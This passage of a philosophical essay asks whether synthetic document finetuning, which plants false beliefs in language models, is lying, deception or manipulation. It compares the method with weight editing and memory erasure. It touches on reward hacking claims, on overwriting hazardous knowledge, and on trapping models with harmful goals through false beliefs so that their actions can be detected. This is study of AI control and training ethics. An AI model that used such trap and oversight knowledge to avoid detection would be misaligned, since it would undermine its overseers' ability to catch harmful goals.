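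If the truthful post is an assertion to Claude, a similar post that made a false claim would be a lie. One of the claims that Hu and colleagues used to generate their documents is that Anthropic's training environments are "completely secure against reward hacking". They described the setting as fictional. But suppose that Anthropic put this claim in a fake post on its own blog, trained Claude on it, and was ready to repeat it if Claude asked. Anthropic couldn't then reply that nobody stands behind the claim, as the cake researchers can.

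## Whether it is still deception if nothing is asserted

Kant's man can deceive the thief by packing his bags, without saying anything to him. The researchers in the cake example may likewise have deceived the model, even if nobody asserted the 450°F figure to it.

Deception is easier to establish than lying. On the traditional definition, a deceiver only has to intentionally cause a false belief that he knows or believes to be false, so it doesn't matter who speaks for Maureen Pratt or whom she addresses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anything that can have beliefs can be deceived, possibly including dogs, chimpanzees and infants.

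If an implanted belief counts as a belief, then by this definition the researchers deceive the model whenever SDF works, and partly deceive it when SDF only partly works, as with the false gravity law.

Many philosophers think this definition is too broad, though, and the cases that trouble them look rather like SDF.

### Ben and the vampires

Gary Fuller gave the standard examples in 1976. Andrew wants Ben to believe, falsely, that there are vampires in England. He might operate on Ben's brain, drug him, or give him an electric shock. He might get Ben to read a book in which somebody else claims to prove that they exist. Or he might write such a book himself and let Ben read it.

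On the traditional definition, Andrew deceives Ben in every case. Fuller thought that Andrew deceives Ben only when Andrew writes the book himself. James Mahon's narrower definition gives the same result as Fuller's view, because it requires the deceiver to bring about evidence and the victim to base the false belief on it. The operation gives Ben no evidence for his false belief, and the other author's book gives him evidence that Andrew didn't bring about.

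In *The relationship between self‐deception and other‐deception*, Wehofsits (2023) also argues that deception requires evidence the deceiver believes to be fake or insufficient. A universe context contains plenty of such evidence, including the invented studies behind the Fibonacci claim.

The verdict on the borrowed book is the hardest to accept. Suppose a developer collected real web pages that repeat a popular myth and trained a model on them to make it believe the myth. By Fuller's reasoning, this isn't deception, but it would be if a generator had written the same pages to order. It is hard to see why the origin of the pages should make so much difference for the model. In any case, the cake researchers can't use this excuse, because they had their documents written to order, and Andrew would still be to blame if he had hired a ghostwriter.

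Mahon's wording also limits deception to "another person", so the researchers would not be deceiving the model if models aren't persons. But the evidence requirement works without that restriction. A poacher who drags a dead rabbit across a path to send a hound the wrong way has given the hound false evidence, and most people would say that he deceived it.

### A book or an operation

SDF is like the false book because it uses meaningful text, and like the operation because it changes the model's parameters directly. A defender of SDF who accepts Mahon's definition will naturally stress the similarity to the operation.

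However, changing the parameters doesn't by itself make SDF like surgery, since reading changes Ben's brain too. Surgery would be a strange way for Ben to learn something about England, whereas nearly all of the network's knowledge came from weight updates.

*Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen 2018) distinguishes deceiving someone from manipulating them into a false belief. A deceiver feeds the victim's judgment false content but otherwise leaves it to work normally, while a manipulator interferes with how it works. Suppose a company makes its tranquilliser pills blue, knowing that people associate blue with calm, and this leads customers to think the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange pills. Cohen counts this as manipulation without deception, because the company has communicated nothing false. Cohen also doesn't count producing false beliefs by brain stimulation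 as deception, because the stimulation bypasses the victim's judgment altogether.

By this test, the cake documents look like false content, since the training program processes them just as it processed true documents in pretraining. But the distinction between false content and damaged judgment is less clear for a network than for a person, because the same weights store the network's information and determine how it assesses a claim. Sutradhar and Roger measured a blurring of real and fictional things, which is damage to judgment, as if the vampire book had left Ben unsure whether *Dracula* was a novel.

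The model also has to believe the claim on the basis of the documents. Suppose Andrew prints his book in a drugged ink that makes people believe any sentence they read. Ben has to understand the words for the ink to work, but he doesn't believe in vampires because of any evidence in the book. A single sentence would have convinced him as well as 300 pages of argument. He would have believed an absurd claim as readily as a likely one, and a warning on the cover would have made no difference.

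SDF mostly doesn't behave like the ink, since it needs thousands of consistent documents and works less well for absurd claims. Some models also defended an implanted claim in debate by citing details from the universe context, much as Ben might quote the book. Those defences could be rationalisations, but they do use the evidence the researchers supplied.

Warnings are the exception. For the more plausible claims, labelling the documents false hardly weakened the belief, which is just what one would expect of the ink. (People also cling to beliefs after learning that the evidence was bad, so a failed warning doesn't prove that evidence played no part.)

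On balance, ordinary SDF is closer to the false book than to the operation. The model's new beliefs depend on what the documents together support, and the researchers made the documents up to produce those beliefs. So it is probably deception even on the narrower definition, provided that models have beliefs at all. The copies that people later use never process the documents, but this is only a weak reason to deny the deception, because Andrew has still deceived Ben if Ben forgets the book and goes on believing in vampires.

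Labelled documents are harder to classify. Nobody is passing them off as evidence, but if the model believes the claim anyway, the researchers are exploiting a weakness in how models learn.

### Editing the belief directly

In the April 2025 exchange, Sam Marks asked Jan Kulveit whether the same objections applied to research that makes a model recall something false by altering its internal activity or editing particular weights. AlphaEdit is one such method. It uses no documents, so there is no text that anyone could have addressed to the model.

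A successful edit is deception on the traditional definition, just as SDF is, but not on Mahon's, because the edit gives the model no evidence. Such an edit is as close to Andrew's operation as anything a developer can do.

Either answer to Marks's question causes some trouble for a critic of SDF. If weight editing is just as objectionable, then the wrong is deliberately giving a model a false belief, and saying that the researchers lied adds little. If weight editing is acceptable, the critic has to explain why altering a model's memory is better than showing it a fake newspaper. Most people would think altering a human's memory is worse. Ben would presumably be far more upset to learn about the operation than about the book, and hearing that the operation didn't count as deception wouldn't comfort him.

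The critic could answer that a developer who edits weights at least hasn't put falsehoods into a channel that it may later need the model to trust. Trust is a large part of Kulveit's case. But this answer holds only as long as the model doesn't know about the editing. A model that knew its developer could rewrite individual facts would have reason to doubt anything it seemed to remember, including a promise of honesty.

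Developers can also remove a true belief without putting a false one in its place. Chisholm and Feehan count this as deception too, but Mahon doesn't. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2004), a company called Lacuna erases clients' memories of their former lovers. Mahon says this makes the clients ignorant but doesn't deceive them. Cohen's *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (2023) likewise distinguishes deceiving people from keeping them in the dark, though withholding information can be deceptive when someone has promised to provide it.

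This matters for one of the main proposed uses of SDF. Wang and colleagues trained models on false information about hazardous subjects to overwrite what they knew. The models then almost always gave the false information, even when users tried to get around their safeguards. If a developer could erase the same knowledge cleanly, or leave it out of the training data, it would get much of the protection without deceiving the model in Mahon's sense. False information still has an advantage, because it may mislead a would-be poisoner.

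### Whether lying would have been worse

Suppose the researchers deceived the model but didn't lie to it. Whether that is any better than lying depends on an old dispute about deception between people. A dying woman asks her doctor how her son is. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was well, but knows he has since been killed. The doctor could lie and say "He's fine", or she could say "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", which is true but just as misleading. Many people feel the second answer is better.

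Philosophers who regard lying as a breach of trust can explain that feeling. David Simpson, for example, holds that a liar openly presents himself as sincere and invites the hearer to trust him on that basis. Other deceivers don't do this, so lying involves "a certain sort of betrayal". The cake researchers never presented themselves to the model as sincere, or as anything else. On this account, what they did shares whatever is wrong with planting false evidence, but they haven't betrayed the model as a liar would.

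Sam Berstler's explanation is instead that liars, unlike people who merely mislead, act unfairly towards everyone else who uses the language. Viebahn objects that some lies aren't unfair in this way, that the account may not fit people's intuitions, and that fairness isn't the only moral difference between lying and misleading. Even if Berstler is right, it isn't obvious how the unfairness would extend to documents that only a training program processes.

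Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading someone is no better than lying to them, everything else being equal, except in some very special contexts. A person who feels that she has to deceive might therefore as well lie. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* sets this argument against Seana Shiffrin's view that lying is distinctively wrong. If Saul is right, the researchers gain little by showing that they never addressed the model.

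The condition "everything else is equal" matters, however. The doctor's two answers come from the same person, speaking to the same patient about the same son. A researcher who plants documents and one who directly begs a model to believe her differ in more than their choice of words, because the second has also asked for the model's trust, which a developer may need later.

A charge of deception can be serious even if nobody has lied. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, include systematic deception among the wrongs that developers could easily commit when aligning an AI system that merits moral consideration. In their view, a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has moral interests of its own. Their main example is Emma, a hypothetical computer emulation of a human brain, whose makers secretly place her in a virtual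 environment to test her. This deceives Emma even if nobody tells her anything false. The same complaint applies to SDF if today's models merit moral consideration. If they don't, even lying to them may not wrong them.

### Manipulation

A third possibility is that SDF is neither lying nor deception. This is the natural view for someone who accepts the evidence requirement and thinks a weight update is more like surgery than reading. It also fits the labelled documents. The obvious remaining name for the practice is manipulation, which philosophers also find hard to define.

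The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes three main approaches, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. SDF fits the first two fairly well, but it doesn't put the model under pressure. On the trickery approach, manipulation puts the victim in a faulty mental state, and it is deception when that state is a belief.

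Some philosophers add that manipulation has to be hidden. Labelled documents would then not count as manipulation, since nothing about them is hidden, but Cohen argues that people can manipulate others openly. A placebo can make patients feel better even when doctors tell them it is a placebo. A document that implants a belief despite the words "this is false" at the top works in a similar way.

Classifying SDF as manipulation rather than deception does not necessarily make it easier to justify. Cohen thinks that there is always some moral reason against deception, whereas much manipulation needs no excuse, because people constantly influence each other by smiling or by waiting for a good moment to ask a favour. But these everyday examples are a poor guide to procedures that rewrite what someone believes. A closer comparison from the free will literature is what the Stanford Encyclopedia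 of Philosophy calls global manipulation, where someone reprograms most of a person's mental states through brainwashing or neurological engineering. Implanting one belief about ovens is much more limited, but the method is not restricted to one belief.

If SDF is manipulation, whether it is wrong depends on other things, most obviously harm. The cake belief probably does the model no harm, although it may lead the model to give users bad baking advice. Wang and colleagues also tested a use that could harm a model more, giving models with harmful goals false beliefs that led them to take actions researchers could detect. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation turns a person's capacity to act on reasons against that person. This trap does something very similar, since the model gives itself away by pursuing its goals sensibly. The trap could still be justified, just as hardly anyone would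 condemn an interrogator who manipulated a terrorist into revealing where a bomb was.

Another common objection is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life. This objection can also apply to true documents. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare* reports that Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) list deceiving an AI and altering its values as separate sources of tension between safety and welfare. Anthropic's constitution documents are meant to shape Claude's values, and would do so without Claude's agreement even if every sentence in them were true. A critic who objects to SDF because it undermines autonomy must therefore explain why sincere training is acceptable, or object to that too.

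Claudia Mills complains that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" instead of as justifications. That almost literally describes choosing training documents for their effect on a model's weights. But her complaint assumes that the victim is an agent who deserves to hear real reasons, and people disagree about whether a language model is such an agent.

Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is ever wrong in itself. She argues that when it is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right. On this view, the critic would have to name a right that the cake model has. One candidate is a right to mental integrity, which philosophers have discussed in connection with manipulation. If models had such a right, AlphaEdit would seem to infringe it at least as clearly as training on 40,000 documents would.
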